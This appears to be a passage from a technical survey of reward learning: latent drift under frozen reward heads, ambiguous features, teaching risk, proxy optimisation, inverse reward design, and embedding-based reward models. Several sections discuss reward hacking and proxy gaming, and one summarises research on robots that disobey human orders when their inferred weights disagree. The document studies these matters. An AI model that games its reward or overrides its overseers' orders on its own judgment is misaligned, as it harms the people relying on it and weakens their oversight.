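Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 agents on a series of small grid puzzles and examined each part of the agent separately. In one test, he froze the actor's weights once it had mastered the first puzzle and kept training the world model on another, which changed the inputs the actor received. In three runs, the frozen actor then scored 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07 on the first puzzle, compared with about 0.96 when it had just learned it.

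That test does not isolate a change of coordinates, because the agent had no access to its old experience and the world model was also losing information about the first puzzle. A second test comes closer because the agent kept all its old experience and continued to train on it, a technique called replay. For the puzzle that agents always forgot, Nijjer re-encoded the old observations with the later world model and measured how strongly fixed action preferences still favoured the right moves. The margin fell to −0.25, compared with +4.5 and +2.7 for two more stable puzzles. The world model could still predict the old puzzle's rewards, so it had retained the information but changed how it represented it.

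The reward head kept up with this movement because it continued training. Nijjer measured the gap between the reward it predicted at moments of success and at moments with no reward. In the three runs, the final gap was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times the gap just after the agent had learned the puzzle. He had predicted that the reward head would forget some puzzles, and he reports that he was wrong. He concludes that heads trained alongside the world model follow the drift, and that frozen heads decay. However, he tested this by freezing the actor rather than the reward head, though both read the same latent states. The agents were also small, with a world model of 17 million parameters, and each experiment had only three runs.

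Orsula and colleagues froze a reward head so that robots could adapt to damage in places where nobody can compute a reward. They trained DreamerV3 agents in simulation with rewards, then took the rewards away and gave each agent one hour to adjust to a fault. A rover had a locked wheel, a spacecraft had three failed thrusters, and a robot arm had a screwdriver bent by 15 degrees. During that hour, the encoder and the reward head stayed frozen, and only the parts of the world model that predict the next latent state kept learning. The actor practised in imagination, using rewards from the frozen head.

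The agents, which all controlled simulated robots, recovered quickly at first and did far better than agents that made no adjustment. Their performance then became unstable and declined, most clearly for the spacecraft and the robot arm. Comparable agents that still received true rewards came close to the level of agents retrained from scratch. Orsula and colleagues think the decline probably happened because the latent space drifted away from the one the reward head had learned. This is plausible in DreamerV3 because the reward head reads both h and z, and h comes from a part that continued to learn. The frozen encoder also takes h as an input, so z could shift too. But they did not measure the drift, and the decline could also have come from the actor learning to exploit errors in the frozen head.

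### How current agents keep the head and the model together

The Dreamer agents have mostly avoided the problem by training the world model and reward head together. In DreamerV3, the environment keeps supplying rewards, and every update to the world model also updates the reward head. This works well for video games, which generate scores automatically. If the rewards are human judgements, people have to keep supplying them, or engineers have to reuse old ones.

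Reward labels can also go out of date. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, describe a test in which the reward changes in one part of an environment and the agent has to work out what this means for places it does not revisit. DreamerV2 adapted poorly. With a large store of past experience, it kept learning from the old rewards, and when the experimenters cleared the store, it forgot the places it was no longer visiting.

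The other obvious way to keep the two together is to stop training the world model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) do this with Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings alone to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, where the game's own program defines what a diamond is. They first train a world model on video. They then add the reward head and train it on recorded rewards, while still training the model to predict video. Finally, they freeze the main network and train the actor in imagination. Training the whole network in that last phase gives slightly better results, but they note in a footnote that the prediction and reward objectives must then stay in force to keep those parts of the system working.

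Freezing suits Dreamer 4 because its recordings never change. It works less well for an agent that gathers new experience. In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026), agents with a world model frozen after its initial training learned less well than agents that kept updating it, because the imagined sequences no longer matched the situations that the improving agents encountered. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, reused trained world models in a simple four-room environment after changing its physical conditions but keeping the rules of behaviour the same. Performance could fall substantially, and the size of the drop depended strongly on the form of the model's observations. Keeping a model fixed preserves the meaning of the reward head's inputs, but the model fits the world less and less well.

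Some designs keep the reward from influencing the latent variables. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes agents that explore out of built-in curiosity, with a separate reward head that learns from the latent states but does not update the world model. The agent's curiosity and predictions therefore shape the latent space, and the reward head has to adapt as that space changes. When the agents later adapt to a task from a few examples, the task's rewards do update the shared model.

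These experiments provide little evidence about very long periods, because they lasted only an hour of robot time or a few puzzles. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties that an agent should have to keep learning throughout its life, including a world model that it continually revises. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent has all ten.

### When one variable becomes two

Labels can correct for a rotation of the latent space because the rotated space encodes the same distinctions as the old one, but a better world model usually encodes new distinctions.

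Suppose the delivery robot's model has a latent variable c for the number of packages delivered, and the robot has learned from its evaluators' ratings that the reward is 2c. The model later improves and now has one variable, a, for the number of packages left on the right desk and another, b, for the number that reach their addressees. During training, everyone was at work and collected their packages, so a and b were equal in every labelled example. The engineers keep all the labels and fit a new head with weights (w_a, w_b).

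Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits the labels perfectly. Now suppose half the staff start working from home, and the robot considers leaving three packages on the desks of people who will not come in. In this state, a = 3 and b = 0.

| Weights (w_a, w_b) | Reward in a training example with a = b = 3 | Reward when a = 3 and b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 6 | 0 |

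The three heads give the same outputs on all the evidence but differ on whether the trip is worth making. Even a million more labels of the old kind would not help, because they would all have a = b. A learning algorithm will still return an answer, and if it penalises large weights, as many do, it will choose (1, 1), the shortest vector that fits. That choice results from the penalty and is not evidence of what the staff want from a delivery.

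With the old variable c, the labels fully determined the reward. Improving the model made the reward ambiguous, although no label changed and no prediction got worse.

### Could the agent simply learn the concept again?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the problem an artefact of the diamond example in a comment on the Arbital page, though some copies omit his name. He mainly argued that an agent that has learned a concept from its perceptions can relearn it the same way. He thinks it even more likely that no separate step would be necessary, because the agent's beliefs about what a word refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics.

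The rotation example supports him. The old head fails only because its weights are specific to one set of coordinates, and a head learned from labelled observations can be relearned in any coordinates. Nijjer's reward heads were relearned continuously, with almost no loss.

The split variable is a harder case for his argument, which requires the method that first fixed the meaning to fix it again. At first there was one unknown weight, and the labels determined it. Now there are two unknown weights, and the same perceptions give only one equation, w_a + w_b = 2. Arbital considers a similar method, in which the agent identifies diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. That method has the same problem here, because every training example of a successful delivery was caused by a package that was left on the right desk and also reached its owner.

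Christiano could reply that a capable agent knows far more than its labels contain. It may know that people send packages so that somebody will receive them, which favours (0, 2). This is a good reply, but it changes the method, because the agent is now reasoning about its evaluators' purposes, which a reward head fitted to labels over a given set of features does not do.

The agent could also ask an evaluator. If the evaluator gives the trip with a = 3 and b = 0 a rating of 0, that one answer shows that w_a must be 0 and w_b must be 2. Knowing which question to ask is difficult because a large world model contains many variables that coincided during training, and most of the differences between them don't matter to anyone. Soares describes a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second. It asks whether the happy, human-shaped things it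 is meant to produce need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. He listed detecting such gaps in the training data as an open problem. Evaluators also have to understand the question, which is easy when it concerns desks and people but would be much harder when it concerns a distinction that only the agent's model makes.

Christiano is also right that a model containing a and b from the beginning would have had the same ambiguity. This is an ordinary lack of information, as in any learning problem with too little variety in its data. Changing the model affects when the question about a and b comes up. It could not come up while the model had only c, and it may first come up years after the evaluators have finished their work.

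Keeping the old head does not avoid the question either. That head has one weight, 2, and takes one input, which used to be c. Connecting the input to a means choosing the weights (2, 0), and connecting it to b means choosing (0, 2).

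## What if something people care about is not among the features?

A fixed feature map can cause harm even if the world model never changes, because it may leave out something people value. The delivery robot's map, for example, leaves out stained carpets. The amount of harm depends on how much people care about the missing feature and how hard the robot optimises the others.

### The teaching risk

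In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) work out how much reward a learner that imitates a teacher might lose. The teacher's true reward is w\*·φ(s), where w\* has length 1. The learner sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), and the matrix A may delete some features or blend several into one.

If two policies differ in their feature expectations by v, and Av = 0, the learner cannot tell them apart. The teaching risk is the most that such an invisible difference can be worth per unit of length:

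ρ(A; w\*) = max w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

Suppose the three features of an office route are packages delivered, trips in the lift and carpets left clean, with true weights w\* = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The lift has weight 0 because the staff don't care about it. If the robot cannot see whether the carpets are left clean, it cannot detect differences of the form (0, 0, c) between routes. The largest value of w\*·v for a vector v of this form with length at most 1 is 0.8, so the teaching risk is 0.8.

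Now suppose that the robot matches the porter's feature expectations perfectly as far as it can see. The difference in true reward between the porter's policy π_T and the robot's policy π_L then obeys

|w\*·μ(π_T) − w\*·μ(π_L)| ≤ ρ × ‖μ(π_T) − μ(π_L)‖.

If the porter averages (3, 1, 2) and the robot (3, 1, 0), the porter earns 3.4 and the robot 1.8. The difference of 1.6 equals the bound, 0.8 × 2. If the robot matches the visible features only to within ε, the bound becomes ε/σ + ρD, where D is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies and σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a difference that the learner can see. In the office example σ is 1, because A leaves the first two features unchanged.

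The risk depends on what the learner cannot observe, and the number of missing features is a poor guide to it. The risk would be 0 if the lift trips were hidden and 0.6 if the deliveries were hidden. If the robot observed only the sum of the first and third features, the risk would be about 0.14, because the worst change it could not detect is swapping a delivery for a clean carpet, and the two are worth nearly the same.

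Better demonstrations don't solve the problem. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that can recognise only the middle cell. The best policy moves right and alternates between the last two cells. To the learner, this looks the same as the worst policy, which moves left and alternates between the first two. A teacher who knows this can limit the damage by demonstrating a mediocre policy that alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, because the worst imitation of that policy alternates between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour.

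In experiments on a grid with 100 features, Haug and colleagues gave learners randomly chosen views of those features. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many learners did well even at fairly high risk, so the bound is often too pessimistic, especially when later rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones. A learner can then do well by travelling to a distant reward that it can recognise.

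### What happens to the attributes that are left out

A robot that optimises a learned reward can do more damage than an imitator, because it may raise the visible features in ways no person would choose. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how severe this damage can be in a simple model. A person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so eventually the robot can raise one only by lowering another. The robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on fewer than L of these attributes and increases with each of them, and it maximises this proxy.

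Their example is a website that ranks posts for its users. The designer values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the ranking starts out with high diversity and well-being:

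| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designer benefits, because revenue and engagement are scarce and increasing either a little takes few resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it divided by the resources the increase uses. In this example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Midway, all four sensitivities are equal. After that, every further gain in the proxy reduces overall utility.

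This outcome follows from their first theorem. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. The resulting loss of utility can be small, as it is here. Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility to u or lower, for any chosen level u. First, for every u, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If the compactness condition fails, the guarantee does not hold for at least one proxy.

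The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among all feasible states worth at least u. From there, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one. The new state has a higher proxy value, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy therefore has to leave the set of states worth at least u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give sufficient conditions for compactness that are easier to check. Utility and resource use must both be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. The sensitivity of each attribute must never rise as the attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. Each additional unit of any attribute must use at least some fixed amount of resources.

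The theorem applies whichever attributes the designer includes, so picking the most important ones only delays the loss. But it holds only if the robot optimises without limit and an omitted attribute can fall very far. A carpet can only get so dirty, and a robot that makes deliveries for eight hours a day will not find every possible trade-off. For such a robot, the theorem indicates the direction of change more than the eventual outcome.

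They consider two remedies. The robot could hold every omitted attribute at its current level, but it would then have to represent those attributes, or at least some broad measure of change in the world. Alternatively, the person could keep replacing the proxy with one built from the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly between replacements, this second remedy guarantees improvement until the sensitivities even out. However, the person must be able to observe all L attributes, and the robot must be able to use any of them when asked. The robot's feature space therefore has to contain everything of value, even if no single proxy does.

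### Ambiguity identification

Soares raised the open problem of getting a system to detect gaps in its training data and ask about them, which MIRI calls ambiguity identification. When a reward is defined over a fixed feature map, only the weights on those features can be ambiguous. If no training example contains a broken vase, the weight on vases is ambiguous, and an algorithm can discover this by checking which weights the data do not determine. No feature represents the stained carpet, so the algorithm can become certain of every weight and still place no value on a clean carpet.

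Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, address the kind of ambiguity that an algorithm can discover. A designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps without lava and never thinks about lava, but the robot later encounters some. Instead of obeying the written reward literally, the robot treats it as evidence of what she wanted. It assumes that she would probably choose a written reward w̃ that leads to good behaviour on the training map M̃:

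P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w\*·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the vector of average feature totals the robot would collect on the training map if it followed w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Since the training map has no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is 0, and every weight on lava explains the designer's choice of w̃ equally well. The robot samples many weight vectors that fit the evidence and plans for the worst of them at each step. Some of these vectors contain a large penalty for lava, so the robot goes around the lava.

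In the experiment, training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The robot that reasoned about the designer's intentions entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. But in this version the feature map already had an indicator for lava, and a designer who had forgotten about lava would not have included one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore ran a harder version without the indicator. Each type of terrain produced a different distribution of 50-number sensor readings, and the designer's reward gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When they fitted a linear reward to the raw readings from 1,000 terrain samples, the robot still mostly avoided lava, because lava produced unfamiliar readings. When they first passed the readings through a classifier trained only on the three familiar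 terrains, every method did much worse, and the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. The robot can be cautious about lava only if φ preserves some difference between lava and familiar terrain, but nobody needs to have named that difference.

This caution applies to unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid a pot of gold if it were unfamiliar, and they suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

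Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend worst-case planning to rewards that need not be weighted sums of listed features. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that a trusted reference policy encounters. The agent then plans for the worst reward consistent with that correlation. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the agent's improvement over that policy is at least

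r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is the agent's average normalised proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference. With r = 0.8 and P = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 when χ² is 2. When χ² is 5 the formula gives −0.4, so there is no guarantee of any improvement.

This protects against an omitted feature without anyone having to identify it, as long as the reward is still a function of the recorded state and action. The guarantee also fails if the agent enters situations the reference policy never reaches. Someone also has to choose r without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues found that a variant restricted to weighted sums of known features gave better policies, and worst cases that people could interpret, but this variant doesn't protect against features outside the list.

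Recent work in robotics returns to Soares's idea of asking. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations. If someone always keeps a cup at the same height but carries it at many different distances from a laptop, the demonstrations give a lot of information about height and little about distance from the laptop. The person might have neglected the distance because the task was physically awkward, or might not care about it. The robot therefore says in plain language which features it is unsure of and requests demonstrations that address them. This recovered the reward significantly better than random requests did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same signal to choose which pairs of behaviours a person should compare. Its features may come from engineers, learning or a language model, but it assumes that a candidate set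 is available. Both methods resolve uncertainty about listed features but cannot detect that a feature is missing.

### When no available feature explains a person's behaviour

A missing feature can still show up in people's behavior. Haug and colleagues prove, under a technical smoothness assumption, that if the teaching risk is above zero, the teacher's best policy looks suboptimal under every non-trivial reward the learner can express. A skilled person therefore appears to the learner to make mistakes. Maximum-entropy IRL allows for mistakes, so it can treat this evidence as noise.

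*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when a robot acts on such a misreading. In each round, a person orders the robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to comply. It uses past orders to estimate how much weight the person gives each feature, then takes the action that scores highest under those weights. If the robot has the right features and the person sometimes gives poor orders, this can serve the person better than blind obedience.

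Milli and colleagues simulated the game with ten actions and ten features, then varied the number of features in the robot's model. With extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than it should have but still approached the best possible performance. With missing features, it obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. They conclude that including too many features is far safer than including too few.

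An order motivated by a missing feature may not be the best choice under any weights. Suppose the delivery robot can deliver one, two or three packages without breaking anything, and the porter orders two because the third trip would dirty the carpet. Three is best if deliveries have positive weight, and one is best if they have negative weight. No weight makes two the single best choice, so the robot will not pick it.

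Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. A robot that uses maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the weights that make the orders most probable, will always follow the first order it receives if any weights make that order optimal. Their robot therefore starts by obeying every order, for ten orders in their simulation, and checks what share of them it would have followed if each had come first. If the share is well below one, features are probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the standard one when features were missing and equally well when none were.

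The test can work without the robot representing the missing feature, but only if that feature affects orders in a way that conflicts with the visible features. If the porter only ever chose between a clean and a dirty route with equal deliveries, both options would have the same φ, and neither choice would look odd to the robot. Obedience also preserves the value of the missing feature only while a person is there to give orders.

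Andreea Bobu and colleagues developed a similar test for the physical pushes people use to correct a robot arm. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that the robot estimate how well its features explain each push and learn less from those they explain badly. A later paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), gives the example of an arm carrying a coffee mug, whose only feature is its distance from the table. When a person pushes the arm down towards the table, the robot learns a weight close to the true one. If the person instead turns the mug upright, a standard robot interprets the push as a preference about height, learns a fictitious weight and starts to oscillate. Bobu and colleagues' robot immediately estimates that its feature explains the push badly, and changes the weight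 much less.

The robot still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright. Low confidence alone doesn't show that a feature is missing, since a clumsy push would also be hard to explain. Bobu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the robot would ideally identify the missing feature too, but a single correction is very little data compared with the number of features that could be missing.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

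In their follow-up, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot that cannot explain a correction asks the person for a different kind of data, called feature traces. Each trace is a sequence of states along which the missing feature steadily decreases from strong to nearly absent. For the mug, a person could start with it tipped over and slowly bring it upright, then repeat this from several positions. The robot learns a function that decreases along every trace, adds it to φ and then learns its weight.

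A trace carries more information about the feature than an ordinary correction because it gives the order of a series of states. The method assumes that people know which aspect of the task they were trying to correct, which is reasonable when they have just made the correction. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu and colleagues report that study participants could teach good features this way and found the procedure intuitive. The resulting reward also generalised better than one a deep network learned directly from raw states and the known features.

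This is the clearest case of a robot learning a feature that nobody put on its list. But the raw state must already contain the information. A robot that records the angle of its gripper can learn "upright", but a delivery robot that records only its position cannot learn "muddy wheels" from any number of traces. The person must also be able to recognise the feature and vary it on purpose.

Haug and colleagues treat a new sensor as another way to teach a feature. The teacher has a fixed list of teachable features and always picks the one that reduces the teaching risk the most. With 70 features on the list, this worked better than choosing at random and nearly as well as simulating the learner's performance with every option, which took far longer. But the teacher has to know w\* and A exactly. A person who knew the true weights could simply state the reward, but Haug and colleagues rule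 this out by assumption because sensors are limited and people need features they can interpret.

### Features from language models

Language models offer another way to find missing features, because they encode a lot of information about what people usually want. A model could suggest carpet cleanliness as a feature before the robot has dirtied a carpet. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses this information in a structured conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They start from a short description of the task and the environment's observation space, discuss the objectives people might have, and write a small set of features as Python functions. A later stage combines the features linearly into a reward.

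During the conversation, the models also classify objectives by whether they can be measured from the observations. If the observations include wheel dirt, a model can write a function for it. Otherwise the objective cannot become a feature, even though a model has proposed it. The designers at least have a chance to notice the gap, which the delivery robot's weights could not have shown them, and add a sensor.

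Other methods use language models to adjust how a robot uses the state description it already has. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model picks out the parts of the state that matter for an instruction, and training discourages the reward network from depending on the rest. In tests with simulated people who cared about up to five features, this matched or beat a network that received the instruction as an ordinary input. The method reduces accidental dependence on irrelevant details, but it cannot supply anything missing from the state description.

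*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) applies a learned reward to objects that were not in its training data. Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations to pack a paintbrush, and now finds modelling clay and a toothbrush. A language model compares the demonstrations with other behaviour in the same scenes and infers an intent, such as packing art supplies. In a second query, the model maps each new object either to a training object with the same role or to a class of distractors. The reward and its feature map stay fixed, but the reward is computed as if the clay were a paintbrush and the toothbrush a distractor.

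Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, and measured how often it picked the one of two trajectories that a person would prefer. It beat the next-best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by similar descriptions, or by asking a language model that was not given the inferred intent. On a real robot arm, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing a phone with other valuables.

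These results show that a language model can often identify which familiar object a new one should be treated as. But GIFT does not add a feature, so it can reward only the properties that mattered for the training objects. If the clay is wet and would ruin the sketchbook, a reward function that treats it as a paintbrush will not account for the damage. The experiments also assumed accurate symbolic descriptions of every object and scene. If a description said only "clay", the language model would have no information about the wetness. GIFT also does not yet abstain when the intent is uncertain.

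## Does a learned embedding supply the missing features?

Designers who cannot think of every feature in advance can use an embedding, which is a feature map that a neural network has learned, usually while training for another task. A language model, for example, turns text into a list of several thousand numbers and uses them to predict the next word. Nobody chose what these numbers stand for. But people write about danger, manners, dirt and most other things they care about, so a network that predicts their writing well probably has to represent those things. A reward function defined over this embedding might penalise a stained carpet even if no designer had thought of carpets.

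### How a reward model is built

A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score behaviour. Engineers who want one for a chatbot usually start from a language model. They remove its output layer, which predicts the next word, and put a reward head in its place, which outputs a single number, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. If x is a user's prompt, y is a response and θ stands for all the network's internal weights, the reward is

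R(x, y) = w·φ_θ(x, y).

This is the weighted sum that Abbeel and Ng used for driving, with a language model in place of their 15 features. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the one an evaluator preferred. Training adjusts the weights to make these labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. A chatbot can then learn to write high-scoring responses through reinforcement learning. Alternatively, it can write n responses and return the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n.

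The engineers also decide which weights to train on the labels. If they freeze the embedding, θ stays the same and training adjusts only w, so the feature space is as fixed as the delivery robot's, though much larger. If they fine-tune the embedding, training also adjusts θ, which changes the feature map. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, because it adds small trainable matrices to a network whose original weights stay frozen. Even with fine-tuning, the features become fixed once the engineers stop training, and the reward model then scores everything with the feature map it has.

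### The distance limit on a frozen embedding

Suppose that a frozen embedding places two situations, A and B, a distance d apart. The difference between their rewards is w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), and the size of a product of two vectors is never greater than the product of their lengths, so

|R(A) − R(B)| ≤ ‖w‖ × d.

If ‖w‖ = 4 and d = 0.05, the rewards can differ by at most 0.2, regardless of the labels. Suppose A is a clean carpet and B is a stained one. Even if every evaluator prefers A, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it at most a 55% chance of winning the comparison.

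Larger weights would raise the limit. Predicting A 95% of the time requires a gap of about 2.9, and therefore a ‖w‖ of at least 59. But a weight vector of that length along d also magnifies every other difference in that direction, including meaningless ones. Two situations one unit apart in that direction would differ in reward by 59. Engineers often penalize large weights to prevent such overreaction, and these penalties keep the limit low. If d is exactly zero, as with the delivery robot's muddy wheels, no weights help.

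The value of d depends on what the network was trained to do before it was used for rewards. A network trained to match photographs with captions could place clean and stained carpets very close together if the captions seldom mention stains.

### Rewards from a vision-language embedding

Some rewards use a frozen embedding without any labels. CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training on captioned images brings each image close to its own caption and pushes it away from others. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a task in one sentence and reward an agent for making its surroundings look like the sentence. If g is the embedding of the sentence and s is the embedding of the current image, both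 scaled to length 1, then

R = g·s.

The sentence supplies the weights that evaluators would otherwise have to teach. Because ‖g‖ = 1, two images a distance d apart can differ in reward by at most d.

Rocamonde and colleagues used this reward to train a simulated humanoid robot, with prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of them watched 100 recordings for each task and counted a recording as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. This is good evidence for the value of broad pretraining. Defining the lotus position by joint angles would be tedious, and nobody had to do it because CLIP had learned the concept from captioned pictures. Larger versions of CLIP gave better rewards, and the robot learned the poses only with the largest public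 version.

On the other three tasks, the robot managed hands on hips 64% of the time, and never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute such failures to known weaknesses of the models, such as poor spatial reasoning, and expect better models to overcome most of them. Newer models may already handle crossed arms, since CLIP is now old. The way the method failed is of more lasting interest. For each task, they evaluated the version of the robot with the highest CLIP reward, and the version chosen for crossed arms never crossed its arms. CLIP gives a similarity score for any sentence and image, and the score doesn't show when CLIP represents the concept badly. Soares's diamond tool had the same fault when it returned zero instead of reporting an error.

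In another experiment, Rocamonde and colleagues used a standard test in which a car has to climb a hill. The agent failed to learn from CLIP's rewards when the simulator drew the scene as a simple diagram, but succeeded once they added realistic textures to the car and the hill and applied a correction described below. The physics and the goal were the same in both versions. They suggest that CLIP gives better rewards for images that resemble its training data, which would make the reward's accuracy depend on how a scene looks.

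The correction discards parts of the embedding that seem irrelevant. It uses a second sentence that describes the neutral situation, such as "a humanoid robot", and draws a line through the embeddings of the two sentences. It then moves the image's embedding part of the way towards the nearest point on that line. Moving it all the way would reduce the feature space to one dimension, position along the line, and anything else a person valued in the scene would not affect the reward. The paper acknowledges that the line may miss relevant information, and reports that most intermediate settings worked better than either extreme.

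*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes another version of the reward, which multiplies the change in the image since the start of the task by the difference between the instruction and its opposite, such as "close microwave" and "open microwave". *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes RoboCLIP, which compares a sentence with the embedding of a whole video. Unlike a single picture, a video can show movement, but the distance limit still applies to whatever embedding the designers pick.

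### Can one embedding serve every reward?

If each embedding misses something, designers might look for one rich enough to express any reward. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) study a version of this approach called forward-backward representation learning. The agent first learns from experience without any reward. When someone later supplies a reward, the agent is supposed to be able to maximise it immediately.

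Suppose the environment has N state-action pairs. For any policy, an N-by-N table can list how likely the agent is to reach each pair in future from each starting pair, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying this table by a list of N rewards gives the value of every starting pair. The method compresses the table by giving each pair a "forward" and a "backward" list of d numbers, and recovers each entry from the product of a forward and a backward list.

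Zheng and colleagues prove that the compression can be exact only if d is at least N. With a smaller d, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values. The agent summarises a reward as d numbers by adding up the backward lists of all N combinations, each weighted by its reward and by how common the combination is. Because this turns N rewards into fewer than N numbers, some reward that is not zero everywhere must have a summary of all zeros. The agent then predicts a value of zero for every starting point. Multiplying that reward by a thousand makes the true values a thousand times larger but leaves the predictions at zero. Even a toy world with three states and three actions needs nine numbers per combination, and a world with continuous positions needs infinitely many.

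The paper's experiments mostly concern a separate difficulty. In the original method, the embedding and the agent's policies depend on each other, so both keep changing during training. In the three-state world, this method still made clear errors after 100,000 training steps. Zheng and colleagues propose a simpler version that learns the embedding for one fixed policy, and its errors in the same world fell to a ten-millionth or less within 40,000 steps. The simpler version is less ambitious, because the agent can then improve on that policy by only one step. Across ten sets of simulated control tasks, it was the best method or close to it on five and did worse than the original on two. The abstract gives the average gain over the original as 24%, while the results caption gives a factor of 1.4.

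None of this involves human labels, but the point about dimensions also applies to reward heads. A linear head over d frozen features can produce only a d-dimensional family of rewards, however many situations there are to score. Most rewards outside the family are ones nobody would want, such as one that gives every conversation an unrelated random number. The theorem therefore rules out an embedding that can express every reward, but leaves open whether a particular embedding can express what people care about.

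### What fine-tuning can separate

Fine-tuning escapes the distance limit because it can move A and B further apart. When an evaluator prefers A, a training step changes the network's weights in proportion to

(1 − P(A over B)) × ∇θ(R(A) − R(B)),

where ∇θ is the direction of change that widens the gap fastest. If the model gives A only a 55% chance, the first factor is 0.45. The push continues, and gets weaker, as the prediction approaches 100%. A network that sees photographs of the floor could develop a stain detector this way, provided that the photographs show the stain.

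Only labelled pairs push the network to separate stained carpets from clean ones, so if the training data contain no comparison in which a stain matters, the objective creates no pressure to do so. If the clean route is also the longer one in every pair, a network that rewards length fits the labels just as well as one that rewards cleanliness.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of mistake in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used the known true rewards of three simulated robot tasks to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They trained small networks on the labels, with no pretraining, and then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards.

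| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

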